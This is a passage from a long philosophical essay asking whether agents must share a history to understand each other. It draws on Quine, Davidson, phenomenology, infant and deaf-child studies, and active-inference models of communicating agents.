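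Quine argues that no number of such tests would settle what the word refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as its ear, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Another translator could choose "undetached rabbit part", adjust his translations of other words to match, and fit everything the speaker ever said or did. Quine thinks there is no fact about which translator is right, because nothing in the meaning of words goes beyond what people do, or would do, in circumstances others can observe.

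In practice the translator will choose "rabbit", because she thinks in terms of rabbits and conversation goes more smoothly if she supposes that the speaker does too. Quine's argument also applies to people who grew up on the same street. So even if he is right, the indeterminacy is not a special obstacle to understanding strangers, lions or machines.

### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson, who had studied with Quine, gave the newcomer a harder job, which he called radical interpretation. She has to work out what a speaker means and what he believes at the same time. A man says "it's raining" partly because of what the words mean in his language and partly because he thinks it is raining. The interpreter could infer his meaning from his beliefs, or his beliefs from his meaning, but at the start she knows neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes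 this as a problem of too many unknowns.

Davidson's principle of charity says that an interpreter must take a speaker to be largely rational and largely right. She assumes that he reasons more or less logically and believes what she would believe in his place, especially about things in plain view. Davidson thought nobody could understand anyone without this principle. He later said that its name was misleading, since it has nothing to do with being kind.

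Suppose the interpreter knows no German and the speaker, Kurt, speaks nothing else.

1. She notes what Kurt says and when. At noon on Saturday he says "es regnet", and it is raining where he is standing.
2. She looks for a pattern. Over several weeks, Kurt accepts "es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is dry.
3. She applies charity. She assumes that Kurt can tell when it is raining, as she can. That fixes his belief, so she can now propose a meaning: "es regnet", said by Kurt at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near him at that time.
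4. She looks for parts that recur. Kurt says "das ist Schnee" when he points at snow, and says "ist weiss" of milk, paper and swans. She concludes that "Schnee" refers to snow and that "ist weiss" is true of white things. She can now interpret "Schnee ist weiss" even if Kurt has never said it.
5. She allows for mistakes. One morning Kurt sees water running down the window, says "es regnet" and picks up his umbrella. The water is coming from a sprinkler. She could decide that "es regnet" means that water is hitting the glass, but once he is outside Kurt sees the sprinkler, puts the umbrella away and says "es regnet nicht". She keeps her interpretation and concludes that he was wrong about the weather.

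The fourth step rules out theories that match true sentences with the wrong truths. Snow is white and grass is green, so a theory on which "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green would correctly count that sentence as true. But the theory would fail when Kurt pointed at a snowdrift and said "das ist Schnee".

If a speaker calls emeralds "blue", an interpreter can decide that by "blue" he means green, or that he means blue and is mistaken about emeralds. Davidson thought the interpreter could choose either, provided she adjusted the rest of her interpretation to fit. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperature different numbers.

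Under charity, the interpreter looks for what causes Kurt to speak, but every remark has many causes. When a child says "table", the causes include the table, the light reaching the child's eyes and the carpenter who built the table. In *The Second Person* (1992), Davidson picks out the right cause by what he calls triangulation. The child and the adult both find tables alike. The child makes similar sounds when tables are around, and the adult finds those sounds alike. Lines drawn from the child and the adult to what each is reacting to meet at the table, so the word is about the table and not the light or the carpenter.

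This works only if the child and the adult sort things in roughly the same way. If the child used one word for tables, thunder and other unrelated things, the adult would find no pattern and could not say what the word was about. So Davidson's account does require the child and the adult to share something, namely similar responses to the same surroundings.

### Why disagreement needs agreement

Davidson argues that an interpreter cannot do without charity, because no interpreter could find that a speaker is wrong about nearly everything. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he asks what makes it true that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. To be wrong about the earth, they had to be thinking about it, and that required them to share many of our other beliefs. If they had also denied that it was under their feet, that rivers ran across it and that crops grew in it, we would have no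 reason to say that their mistake was about the earth.

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) uses this kind of reasoning to argue against the idea that some cultures have concepts no outsider could translate. He says that two points of view can differ only if there is a common system of coordinates on which to plot them. He notes that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean, even though Whorf had argued that the two languages could not "be calibrated".

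Davidson considers whether a chain of translations could lead to a language we cannot translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had translated their words correctly.

If Davidson is right, understanding someone requires a large overlap in beliefs, similar standards of reasoning, and similar responses to a world that both can observe. It does not require a common past. Kurt and the interpreter may have had no dealings with each other before she arrived. They don't even need a common language to begin with, since Davidson held that shared conventions make communication easier but are not essential. Learning about Kurt's life may help the interpreter to understand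 him, but she need not have shared it. (Davidson did think a speaker needs a past of his own, as his story of Swampman, a creature without one, illustrates.)

Davidson therefore supports a version of the premise that agents need shared structure, but he undermines the premise that only shared history can supply it. His support is limited because the interpreter works from what Kurt says and does. She needs his beliefs about the rain to match hers, but they don't have to come from the same kind of process in his head.

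### Objections to charity

Davidson also thought that charity answered scepticism, because if any competent interpreter must find a speaker largely right, nobody can be wrong about nearly everything. The philosopher Barry Stroud objected that charity guarantees only that the interpreter and the speaker agree. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, illustrates the objection with two brains in vats, wired together to share a hallucination. Each takes the other to believe that it has hands and that the day is sunny, and these beliefs are false.

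Thorpe defends Davidson by arguing that Davidson's principle always required truth and not just agreement. An interpreter with mostly false beliefs about a speaker's surroundings would then misinterpret the speaker. This matters a great deal for scepticism, but less for whether unlike agents can understand each other. The two brains may understand each other while being wrong about the weather if agreement is enough, but if truth is needed, they must also have mostly true beliefs about their surroundings. Neither version requires them to share a history.

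Richard Grandy, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), objected that charity, which interprets speakers as being right as often as possible, can make them right when they are plainly wrong. In his example, Paul says at a party that the man with a martini is a philosopher. He is talking about a man in front of him, who is not a philosopher and has only water in his martini glass. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. A charitable interpreter would take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, but nearly anyone at the party would say that Paul had made a mistake about the man in front of him.

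Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead of charity. The interpreter should attribute to the speaker the beliefs and desires she would have in his position, including any mistaken beliefs. Davidson's later version of charity is close to this, since it aims to make the speaker intelligible, which sometimes requires attributing a false belief to him.

The principle works well between people, but it requires the interpreter and the speaker to be more alike than charity does. The interpreter knows why Paul went wrong because she would have made the same mistake about the glass. A lion might be wrong about quite different things. She could learn what they were by watching lions for long enough, but not by imagining herself in the lion's place.

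Interpretation might never reveal what another creature's experience is like. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel points out that bats perceive the world by sonar, and that there is presumably something it is like for a bat to do so. A person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic is imagining only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel concludes that there may be facts that humans will never be able to conceive. He also says that one creature can know what another's experience is like only if it is similar enough to take up the other's point of view. This requires shared structure, though again not a shared past.

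In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel uses a similar thought against Davidson. People with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand general relativity. If one of them argued that nothing could exist that they couldn't conceive, he would be wrong, and there could be beings whose thoughts are as far beyond us as relativity is beyond them. Davidson can reply that adults and nine-year-olds understand a good deal of what they say to each other, and that his main argument is against total failure. But even if total failure is impossible, we might still be unable to understand whole areas of another mind. Ellis argues in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson assumes an interpreter could in principle discover everything a speaker believes. Anyone who thinks of the mind as private can reject that assumption.

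These limits may matter less for mutual understanding than they seem to. A man blind from birth is waiting to cross the road with his sighted sister. She says the light has turned green, and he steps off the kerb. He knows what drivers do at a green light and why she let go of his sleeve, but he does not know what green looks like. They understand each other's meaning and reasons, and can rely on each other. He lacks only the experience of seeing green, which a whole childhood with his sister has not given him.

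### Linguists who start from scratch

Some linguists have actually done what Quine and Davidson imagined. The American linguist Kenneth Pike used to demonstrate it to audiences with a speaker of a language he didn't know. To avoid falling back on English, he spoke to the person only in Mixtec, a language of Mexico. He would hold up a leaf, then a stick, then two leaves, and write down what the speaker said each time. He then acted things out to get simple sentences. Within an hour he usually had a list of words and the beginnings of a grammar.

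Pike did not have to rule out "undetached leaf parts" as the meaning of the speaker's word, because both he and the speaker took a whole leaf to be the natural thing to name. The speaker could also tell that a man holding up a leaf and looking expectant wanted a word for it. Wittgenstein thought it an important fact about human beings that they react to pointing by looking where the finger points; a cat tends to look at the finger. Monolingual fieldwork shows that two people can start to understand each other without a common culture or any previous dealings. It cannot show whether they could do so without common descent or a human childhood, because linguists and the people they visit have both.

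It can also leave a linguist in the traveller's position. In 1977 Daniel Everett went as a missionary to live with the Pirahã, a small people of the Brazilian Amazon. Earlier missionaries had studied the language, but the Pirahã spoke very little Portuguese, and he learned mostly by talking to them. In *Don't Sleep, There Are Snakes* (2008), he recalls telling them, once he spoke their language well, how his stepmother's suicide had helped to bring him to God. The story had moved people at home, but the Pirahã burst out laughing. When he asked why, they said that Pirahãs don't kill themselves.

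## Bodies, infancy and culture in understanding other people

Everett and the Pirahã had grown up with different customs, but they had the same kind of body and had all once been babies. Phenomenologists, who try to describe experience from the point of view of the person having it, have argued that people understand each other through their bodies. Psychologists who study infants have argued that this ability begins in a baby's first months with a parent. Both groups write about intersubjectivity, the relation in which subjects experience each other as subjects and share a world.

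### A body like mine

In *Cartesian Meditations* (1931), Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, starts from a difference between people and things. An observer who sees only the front of a house takes it to have a back, and can walk round to check. The observer also takes another person to have a mind, but can't perceive that mind from any position. If that were possible, Husserl says, the other person's experiences would simply be the observer's own.

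He explains how people experience other minds by what he calls pairing. Suppose a woman sees a man coming down the street.

1. Her own body is always present to her as a living body, which she feels and moves.
2. The man's body looks similar to hers.
3. Similar things that appear together form a pair, and each takes on some of the sense of the other. She therefore sees his body as a living one too.
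4. She cannot feel or move his body from within, so she experiences it as someone else's.
5. What he does next confirms this or fails to. If his behaviour stops hanging together, she sees only a sham organism.

Husserl denies that the woman infers any of this. A child who has once grasped what scissors are sees the next pair as scissors at a glance, without comparing it with the first. The child needs to have seen scissors before, but the woman doesn't need even that much past experience, because she pairs the man with her own body, which is always there.

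She also takes the man to see the street as she would see it from where he is. So Husserl's account requires similar bodies and a space that both people can move around in, but not a shared past. The bodies can be only partly similar, and Husserl treats animals as variants of the human case.

The second step is a problem because her body doesn't look to her the way his does. She sees his face but not her own, and she mostly feels her legs rather than watching them. *Intersubjectivity and naturalism* (2001) argues that she can find the two bodies similar only if she already regards her own as an object in the world, and that regarding it this way already presupposes other people. If so, the experience of others cannot begin with resemblance.

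Maurice Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) has an example that avoids this difficulty. When he playfully takes a fifteen-month-old baby's finger between his teeth and pretends to bite it, the baby opens its mouth. The baby has hardly ever looked in a mirror, and its teeth don't look like his. But for Merleau-Ponty, the two bodies match in what they can do, because the baby feels its own jaws as something to bite with and sees that his can do the same.

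Merleau-Ponty admits that he does not understand the mating display of a dog, still less that of a praying mantis. He does not even understand how people express emotion in circles very unlike his own. On his account, understanding others therefore requires a body with similar powers and, for much of what people express, similar habits. People usually pick up such habits by living in a culture, so he comes closer than Husserl to requiring a common past, although he requires the similar habits rather than the common past itself.

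Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues, which suggests that babies are born able to connect the mouth they feel with the mouths they see. But Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies repeatedly over their first nine weeks and found no sign of imitation. If babies have to learn the connection, perhaps from adults who copy them, then they need early contact with other people as well as a human body.

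Infants don't need to see a body like their own to treat something as an agent. Beier and Carey (2013) describe several redundant ways babies identify agents, and resemblance to a person or an animal is only one of them. In a 1998 study by Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey, twelve-month-olds saw a furry object with no face. When it beeped and flashed in response to what they did, they tended to turn the way it turned, as if to see what it was looking at. They did this much less when the beeps and flashes were unrelated to their behavior. The object's responsiveness led the babies to treat it, mistakenly, as an agent, whereas Husserl expected that to depend on a similar body.

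### Growing older together

Alfred Schutz, who brought phenomenology into sociology, thought that people in daily life don't wonder whether others have minds. They assume that their standpoints are interchangeable, so if two people at a table swapped seats, each would see what the other sees now. They also assume that the differences between their lives don't matter for what they are doing. They hold both assumptions until something goes wrong. Making these assumptions requires a common world and some common purposes, but the people need not have met.

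Schutz does speak of a common past when he describes *consociates*, people who are present to each other in the same place at the same time. He contrasts them with contemporaries, such as the postal workers who will handle a letter, whom the sender knows only as a type. He says consociates grow older together, which can happen in moments. In his example from *The Phenomenology of the Social World* (1932), two people watch a bird fly past. Neither can know exactly what the other is experiencing, but each can see that the other is following the bird too.

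Within a few seconds, two strangers can therefore acquire all the common past that Schutz requires. Carvalho (2023) argues in *Growing Old Together* that this leaves something out, because "growing old together" is necessarily embodied in a way that Schutz's "growing older together" is not. Unlike the bird-watchers, the woman in the café and her friend have watched each other's hair turn grey.

Schutz wrote in 1942 that people will go on taking the "we" for granted as long as they are born to mothers and raised by them, rather than concocted "like homunculi in retorts". He offered little argument for this observation, but it suggests that the sense of "we" begins in infancy.

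### Babies and their mothers

The psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen filmed mothers and babies face to face and found that they were already taking part in something like conversation. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022) describe his two stages of intersubjectivity in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*. In primary intersubjectivity, which begins at birth, baby and mother coordinate looks, sounds, expressions and gestures. Secondary intersubjectivity develops at around nine months and brings in the things around them. For example, a baby points at a dog, then looks back to check that her mother has seen it too.

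At two months, babies and mothers already take turns making sounds, with little overlap. Terrace and colleagues describe a study of 132 pairs in which researchers coded films of four-month-olds second by second. Each partner's face, voice and gaze followed changes in the other's, though mothers adjusted more than babies did.

A baby might do this simply because a smiling face is pleasant, without noticing that the smiles are replies. Lynne Murray and Trevarthen tested this in 1985 with babies between six and twelve weeks old, who saw their mothers over closed-circuit television. The babies first interacted with their mothers live, then saw a recording of them from a few minutes earlier. The babies became upset when they saw the same smiles and heard the same voice, but no longer in response to what they did.

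But the recording came after the live period, so the babies may just have been getting tired. Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian (1998) repeated the comparison with two-month-olds and did not find the effect. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2‐month‐olds*, added a second live period and switched between live and recorded pictures without a break. During the recording, the two-month-olds smiled less, looked at their mothers less and frowned more. When the live picture came back, seven of the ten cheered up again, which is unlikely if they were just tired, though ten is a small sample. According to Terrace and colleagues, babies react to the recording by four months, and only some studies find the reaction earlier.

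So within a few months babies expect people to respond to them. A stranger can meet that expectation as well as a mother can, since four-month-olds also matched the length of their pauses to those of adults they didn't know. They didn't need a shared history with a particular adult to take turns, because they had learned, or were ready from birth, to do so with people in general.

Live responses also seem to help babies learn. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes 12 sessions of Mandarin. Those who played with a Mandarin speaker could still tell Mandarin sounds apart afterwards. Those who saw or heard recordings of the same speakers lost this ability, as did babies who had heard no Mandarin.

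The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives more weight to the second stage. He proposes that at about nine months babies acquire *shared intentionality*, the ability and the wish to share attention and goals with others and to know that they are sharing them. He thinks it evolved when early humans could get enough food only by working together. Vasil and colleagues summarise some of the evidence. Apes raised by people sometimes point, but only when they expect a human to fetch them something. Human babies are dissatisfied if an adult ignores what they point at, or looks at it without sharing their feeling about it.

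Terrace and colleagues dispute that there is a sudden change at nine months. In one study, babies were already coordinating attention to objects with their mothers and with strangers at five months, and they did so with more pleasure as they got older. Terrace and colleagues agree with Tomasello that the ability has evolutionary origins, but they think it also requires months of responsive care, because secondary intersubjectivity grows out of primary intersubjectivity.

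### Finding another person on a line

When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they sometimes both step to the same side, then both step back, and for a few seconds neither can get past. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo used this example in 2007 to show that an interaction can continue even though neither person wants it to. They are enactivists, who hold that minds consist in what living things do with their surroundings and mostly reject the idea that people understand others by running predictive models of them. They argue that people make sense of the world by acting in it, and that when two people's actions affect each other, they can make sense of things that neither could alone. They call this *participatory sense-making*.

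Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart (2009) devised an experiment that reduces interaction to almost nothing. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart 2012) describes the setup. Ten pairs of blindfolded people sat in separate rooms, and each person used a mouse to move a marker along an invisible line whose ends joined to form a loop. They felt a tap on one finger whenever their marker touched one of three things: the partner's marker, a fixed object, or a decoy that followed the partner's marker at a constant distance and so moved exactly as it did. All three felt the same. But when the two markers met, both people felt a tap, whereas when one person touched the decoy, the partner felt nothing. The participants had to click when they thought they had met their partner.

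| | Partner | Decoy | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all taps | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of all clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Ratio of clicks to taps | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Two thirds of the clicks were right, but the last row shows that a tap from the decoy was at least as likely to lead to a click as a tap from the partner, so people could not tell the two apart. They did well because they met their partner far more often than the decoy, which neither person could have brought about alone. Anyone who felt a tap tended to turn back and look for its cause. When both people did this at once, they kept running into each other, but a person who turned back for the decoy usually found it gone, because the partner had felt nothing and moved on.

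Critics replied that a machine clicking at random would have scored about as well. The interaction had brought the two people together, but neither had recognised the other. Lenay and Stewart then gave each object its own sound, and by the last session 85 percent of 20 participants matched all three correctly. Others objected that even this might show only that people noticed which moving object they heard most often.

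In *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) went back to identical taps but told 17 pairs to work as teams and help each other. Each pair played 15 one-minute rounds, with one click per person per round, without learning whether their clicks were right. The median accuracy was 92 percent. This time a tap from the partner was nearly twice as likely to lead to a click as one from the decoy. Both people were right in 131 rounds, and only one was right in 76. Participants reported a clearer sense of the other's presence when both were right (3.11 on a four-point scale) than when only one was (2.75). But ratings for wrong clicks averaged 2.89, so this feeling was a poor guide to whether the partner was actually there.

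Froese and colleagues conclude that the interaction was part of the recognition itself. Their results are also compatible with the view that recognition takes place in each person's head and that taking turns gave each person better evidence.

The experiment does show how little two people need to have in common to find each other. They had the same equipment and the same habit of turning back, but on the line they could use little of what they usually know about people. Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hiroyuki Iizuka (2008) found that pairs of simple simulated agents also found each other and kept interacting, so this kind of coordination does not require a childhood or a culture, though it is much simpler than understanding what somebody means by "the usual".

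### Growing up without conversation

Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom can't sign well when the child is small. These children have human bodies and usually plenty of care, but they miss most of the talk around them. Deaf children of deaf parents generally learn a sign language from the start. Comparing the two groups shows what difference conversation makes.

Psychologists often use false-belief tests, such as asking children where a boy will look for his toy train if he puts it under the bed and his brother moves it to the toy box while he is out. Most hearing children get this right by about five. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal (1995) gave such a test to 26 deaf Australian children aged eight to thirteen, and about two thirds of them failed. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) tested 176 deaf children between about four and eight. Deafness was not the cause of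 the difficulty, since children with deaf parents did as well as hearing children. Those with hearing parents were behind, even on versions of the test that needed very little language.

In Nicaragua, cohorts of signers have had different access to language. Schools that opened in Managua in the 1970s brought together deaf children who had only had gestures they used at home, and these children began to create a sign language. Later, younger children learned it from them and made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested fewer than twenty signers from the two groups, using pictures so that the test needed little language. The older signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing and generally failed, while the younger signers did much better. Two years later, the older signers were using more of these signs and their scores had improved.

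The older signers had lived among other people for more than twenty years, so having a great deal of human company had not been enough. But they made up much of the difference as adults, so they had not needed to do it in childhood. They needed a language in which people talk about what others think. (Failing this test doesn't mean that they understood nothing about other people. They had jobs and friends.)

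Studies like this compare people who may differ in other ways, but a training experiment points to the same conclusion. Heidemarie Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) showed 138 three-year-olds objects that were not what they seemed. Children who talked with an adult about the objects, including what people would think they were, got better at false-belief tests, while children who saw the same objects with hardly any talk did not.

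Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith (2014), in *The Cultural Evolution of Mind Reading*, propose that people learn to work out others' thoughts much as they learn to read print. In their account, adults teach children, over several years, to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and each generation passes the practice on. They cite a study of more than a thousand pairs of five-year-old twins, in which environment explained most of the differences in how well children understood minds. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because genes could still build the basic ability in every child, as Yudkowsky's argument about complex adaptations would suggest, and a study of differences between children would not detect that.

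Results with babies are harder for the proposal to explain. In a 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, fifteen-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for a toy where she had no reason to think it was. The babies were too young to have learned about beliefs through conversation. Some later attempts to find such understanding in babies have failed. Heyes and Frith also allow for a simpler, automatic ability that needs no teaching.

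### Whether there could be another way to learn

The evidence supports the claim that responsive care and conversation help children to understand others. Without conversation, children may go for years without grasping that people can be wrong about where things are. There is much weaker support for the claim that two people must share a past to understand each other. A deaf child in Boston and a hearing child in Nairobi can both learn that people act on false beliefs, even though they learn it from different parents and in different languages.

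The fact that people learn something one way doesn't show that it can't be learned another way. For over three thousand years, anyone who could read Egyptian hieroglyphs had learned from someone else who could. Jean-François Champollion learned to read them in the 1820s without such a teacher. He still relied on what other people had left behind, using the Rosetta Stone, where the same decree also appears in Greek, and his knowledge of Coptic, a late form of Egyptian.

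De Jaegher and Di Paolo think of understanding as something people do together. An enactivist can therefore object that the comparison treats it as a skill, which somebody could acquire in one way or another. When two dancers improvise a tango, the way each responds to the other is the dance, so they couldn't have reached it by some other method. In the same way, when two friends quarrel and make up, doing so is part of how they understand each other. Somebody who had only read about the quarrel would not have that understanding, even with every fact correct.

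This is a good reason to count live interaction as part of some kinds of understanding. But two dancers can improvise together on the night they meet. It matters that they respond to each other as they dance, but their past lessons are not part of the dance, even if those lessons affect how well they do. An enactivist might argue that infancy is also part of understanding because people bring habits from their first months into every later encounter. They probably do, but then each partner needs the habits rather than the infancy itself, and whether only a human infancy could produce them is still an open question. Many enactivists add that only a living being can take part in sense-making. That requirement concerns what each partner is, and two living beings could satisfy it without a shared past.

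## Whether predicting another agent requires the same internal model

Unlike most enactivists, the neuroscientists Friston and Frith think people understand each other by running predictive models. Their paper *A Duet for one* comes closest to giving a formal argument for the second premise, that anticipating another agent requires a shared model of the world.

### Predicting one's own sensations

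According to the theory of predictive coding, a brain uses its generative model to predict what its senses will deliver next. Higher levels of the brain send predictions down to lower levels. The lower levels send back the error, which is the difference between the prediction and the signal that arrived. The higher levels then revise their estimate of what is causing the signal until little error remains. The brain also weights each error by its precision, meaning how reliable it takes the signal to be:

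weighted error = precision × (signal − prediction)

Friston and Frith simulated a bird that had a model of a song. When they cut off the last chirps, its prediction error rose sharply during the silence because the model was still predicting sound. For a moment, the bird's estimate of what it was hearing included one of the missing chirps, at the right time but too low in pitch.

According to active inference, a brain can also remove a prediction error by acting. Someone reaching for a cup predicts the feeling of her hand around it, and her reflexes move her arm until the prediction comes true. Until then, the feeling in her arm is evidence that her hand is somewhere else. Her brain has to give that evidence little weight, or she would abandon the prediction and never move. The simulated birds likewise have to give little weight to what they hear while singing, so they take turns to sing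 and listen.

### One model for two singers

Suppose Ruth and Tom are singing in the dark and can hear only each other. To predict what she will hear, Ruth has to model Tom. What Tom sings depends on what he expects of Ruth, so her model of him has to include his model of her, which includes her model of him, and so on. No brain could hold this endless series of models, just as none could hold the endless list of beliefs that the strictest definition of common ground requires.

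In Friston and Frith's solution, Ruth doesn't need a separate model of Tom. If both know the same song, she can treat every note as coming from the song, whoever is singing. She uses the song to predict the next note, which she will sing if it is her turn and hear if it is his. As Friston and Frith put it, such brains "do not predict each other – they predict themselves". This works only if Tom produces notes in the same way as Ruth, because she infers his state by working out what state she would be in if she had produced the notes herself.

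### The two songbirds

In the simulation, each bird's song came from two linked Lorenz attractors. A Lorenz attractor is the pattern traced by three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used to study convection:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

For some values of σ, ρ and β, the three variables never settle or repeat. The system is also chaotic, so two copies that start from almost the same point soon diverge. In each bird, a fast attractor produced the chirps, with one variable setting their pitch, between two and five kilohertz, and another their loudness. A second attractor, about ten times slower, arranged the chirps into a song by controlling ρ in the fast one. The chirping died away when ρ fell low enough, and a new run of chirps began when it rose.

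Friston and Frith gave both birds the same equations but started them at random points. Each bird sang for two seconds while the other listened, and then they swapped. Their songs diverged when the birds could not hear each other and synchronised almost immediately when they could. By the end of its first turn at listening, a bird had corrected its estimates so well that it could continue the song where the other had stopped. Each passage was different from the last, so the bird was not copying.

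Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook with that title, describes a version in which the birds take turns singing without a set schedule. A bird that hears the song it predicts has no prediction error to remove, so it stays quiet. When the other bird stops, the silence creates a prediction error, and the listener removes it by singing.

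In their conclusion, Friston and Frith say that the simulation worked only because both birds had the same generative model. The birds had the same model because the same people had programmed them, not because they had a common past. So if the simulation supports the second premise, it also counts against the third, which says that the right kind of similarity comes only from shared history. A defender of the third premise can reply that conversation requires far more similarity than a duet does, which is probably true, but this does not show that a designer could not supply it.

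A model that belongs equally to both singers also cannot represent differences between their wants or beliefs. The woman's friend in the café may drink coffee himself and still know that she wants tea. A child who has watched his brother's train go into the toy box can predict that his brother will look under the bed. Both predictions depend on keeping the other person's wants or beliefs separate from one's own. Friston and Frith acknowledge that they have modelled only a very elementary form of communication and left out such things as deceit.

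### Synchrony without resemblance

The two birds showed *identical synchrony*, meaning that the states of their models, x and y, were nearly equal at any moment. Identical synchrony (y = x) is a special case of *generalised synchrony*, in which y = f(x) for some fixed rule f. Anyone who knows x and the rule can work out y, even if x and y look nothing alike. In the 1660s, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into a common rhythm, with one pendulum swinging left as the other swung right.

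Two agents can be in generalised synchrony without being the same. Friston and Frith use the idea to describe teaching, and their example is Karl Friston explaining the concept of free energy to Chris Frith. If Frith says something unexpected, Friston realises that Frith has not yet understood, and if Friston says something unexpected, Frith realises that his own concept is still not quite right. By the end, each can predict what the other will say, and both have changed, though Frith has changed much more.

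But generalised synchrony is not enough for anticipation. Huygens could predict one clock from the other, but neither clock predicted anything. Even if a rule connects Ruth's state to Tom's, she can anticipate him only if she has learned that rule or something that serves the same purpose.

### Birds that start out different

Friston and Frith (2015), in *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, asked how two agents might come to share a model. They repeated the duet but changed one number, θ, which determines how strongly the slow attractor controls the fast one. The first bird started with a θ of 0.5 and a plainer song than the second, which had a θ of 1. After each exchange, the birds updated their estimates of θ from what they had heard. Over 32 one-second exchanges, the two values converged and the birds synchronized.

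The second bird seemed to be teaching the first, but it also needed the first to keep its own song. When the birds could not hear each other, both heard only silence and learned to predict it. Their songs became simpler and simpler, and had disappeared by about the sixteenth exchange.

The result suggests that agents can acquire or complete a shared model by interacting. The history they need would then be the interaction itself, which lasted about half a minute in this case. But the birds already shared the equations and the high-level song, and differed only in how they turned that song into chirps, which Friston and Frith compare to a difference in vocabulary. Friston and Frith also needed several tries to find a parameter that the birds could learn efficiently, because each bird had to estimate it while also tracking a chaotic song. They describe learning as a "sufficient explanation"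 for how synchrony emerges.

### Other ways to stop the regress

Friston, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference*, extended this approach to simulated agents that play Twenty Questions. They too say that sharing a generative model is "sufficient" for working out what the other party means. That leaves open whether agents could work it out without sharing one, which the second premise denies. *A Duet for one* calls its solution "necessary", but in the sense that synchrony must emerge once two similar systems are trying to predict each other. It does not mean that only similar systems can predict each other.

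The regress also stops if one of the agents stops reasoning after a step or two. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) placed two simulated agents, red and purple, at opposite corners of a three-by-three grid with the goal of swapping places. The shortest route for both went through the middle square. When neither agent reasoned about the other's beliefs, they collided there and got stuck permanently. In a second version, the red agent kept two sets of beliefs, its own and those it attributed to purple. It predicted that purple would head for the middle, so it went around the edge. In another task, both agents knew where one apple was. Red predicted that purple would go for it, looked elsewhere and found another.

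Red reasoned only one level deep, considering what purple believed but not what purple believed about red. This was enough partly because purple took red to be moving at random, so there was nothing further to model. If both agents had reasoned as red did, each would have wrongly expected the other to cut through the middle. Red also knew purple's goals in advance, and the two agents had similar designs. So the study shows that an agent can plan with separate models of itself and another agent, but not that it could have coped with a very different mind.

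An agent can also predict behaviour without modelling a mind. A cyclist learns that buses wait if she is level with the driver's window and pull out if she is further back. The driver's decision depends on what he thinks she will do, but she only needs to know how buses respond to cyclists. She can treat his response as a regularity in the world, so she avoids the regress of working out what he thinks she thinks he will do, and so on.

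*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) in effect combines the two approaches. Its agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent represents its opponent with a model of the same form as its own. It uses the opponent's past moves to estimate how inclined the opponent is to cooperate, how much it reciprocates, how consistently it chooses the better option and how much it cares about the other player's score. But a separate component makes the predictions from the record of play, so the agent never runs its model as if it were the opponent.

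The agents that gave no weight to the other player's score mostly defected, however well they modelled that player. Those that gave it weight could sustain cooperation, although a partner that gave their score much less weight could exploit them. Predicting each other was therefore not enough for two agents to rely on each other.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives a general formula for this kind of prediction. In a simplified form, with m standing for the possible states of the other agent's mind, it is:

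P(action) = sum over m of P(action given m) × P(m given what I have observed)

Suppose a new waiter thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a customer is avoiding caffeine. He thinks she will order herbal tea with a probability of 0.9 if she is and 0.2 if she isn't. He should then expect herbal tea with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. He can make this prediction without avoiding caffeine himself. The paper then proposes a map that translates between one agent's states and another's, so that each could keep its own way of representing the world.

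### Simulation and theory

There is an old dispute about whether people predict one another by knowing how minds work or by relying on the likeness between their own minds and others'. Supporters of *theory-theory* hold that people know a good deal about how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and apply this knowledge to others. Supporters of *simulation theory* hold that people imagine themselves in the other person's position, make a decision using pretended beliefs and desires, and attribute the result to the other person. On this view, people have to keep the pretended states separate from their real ones, or they would act on them.

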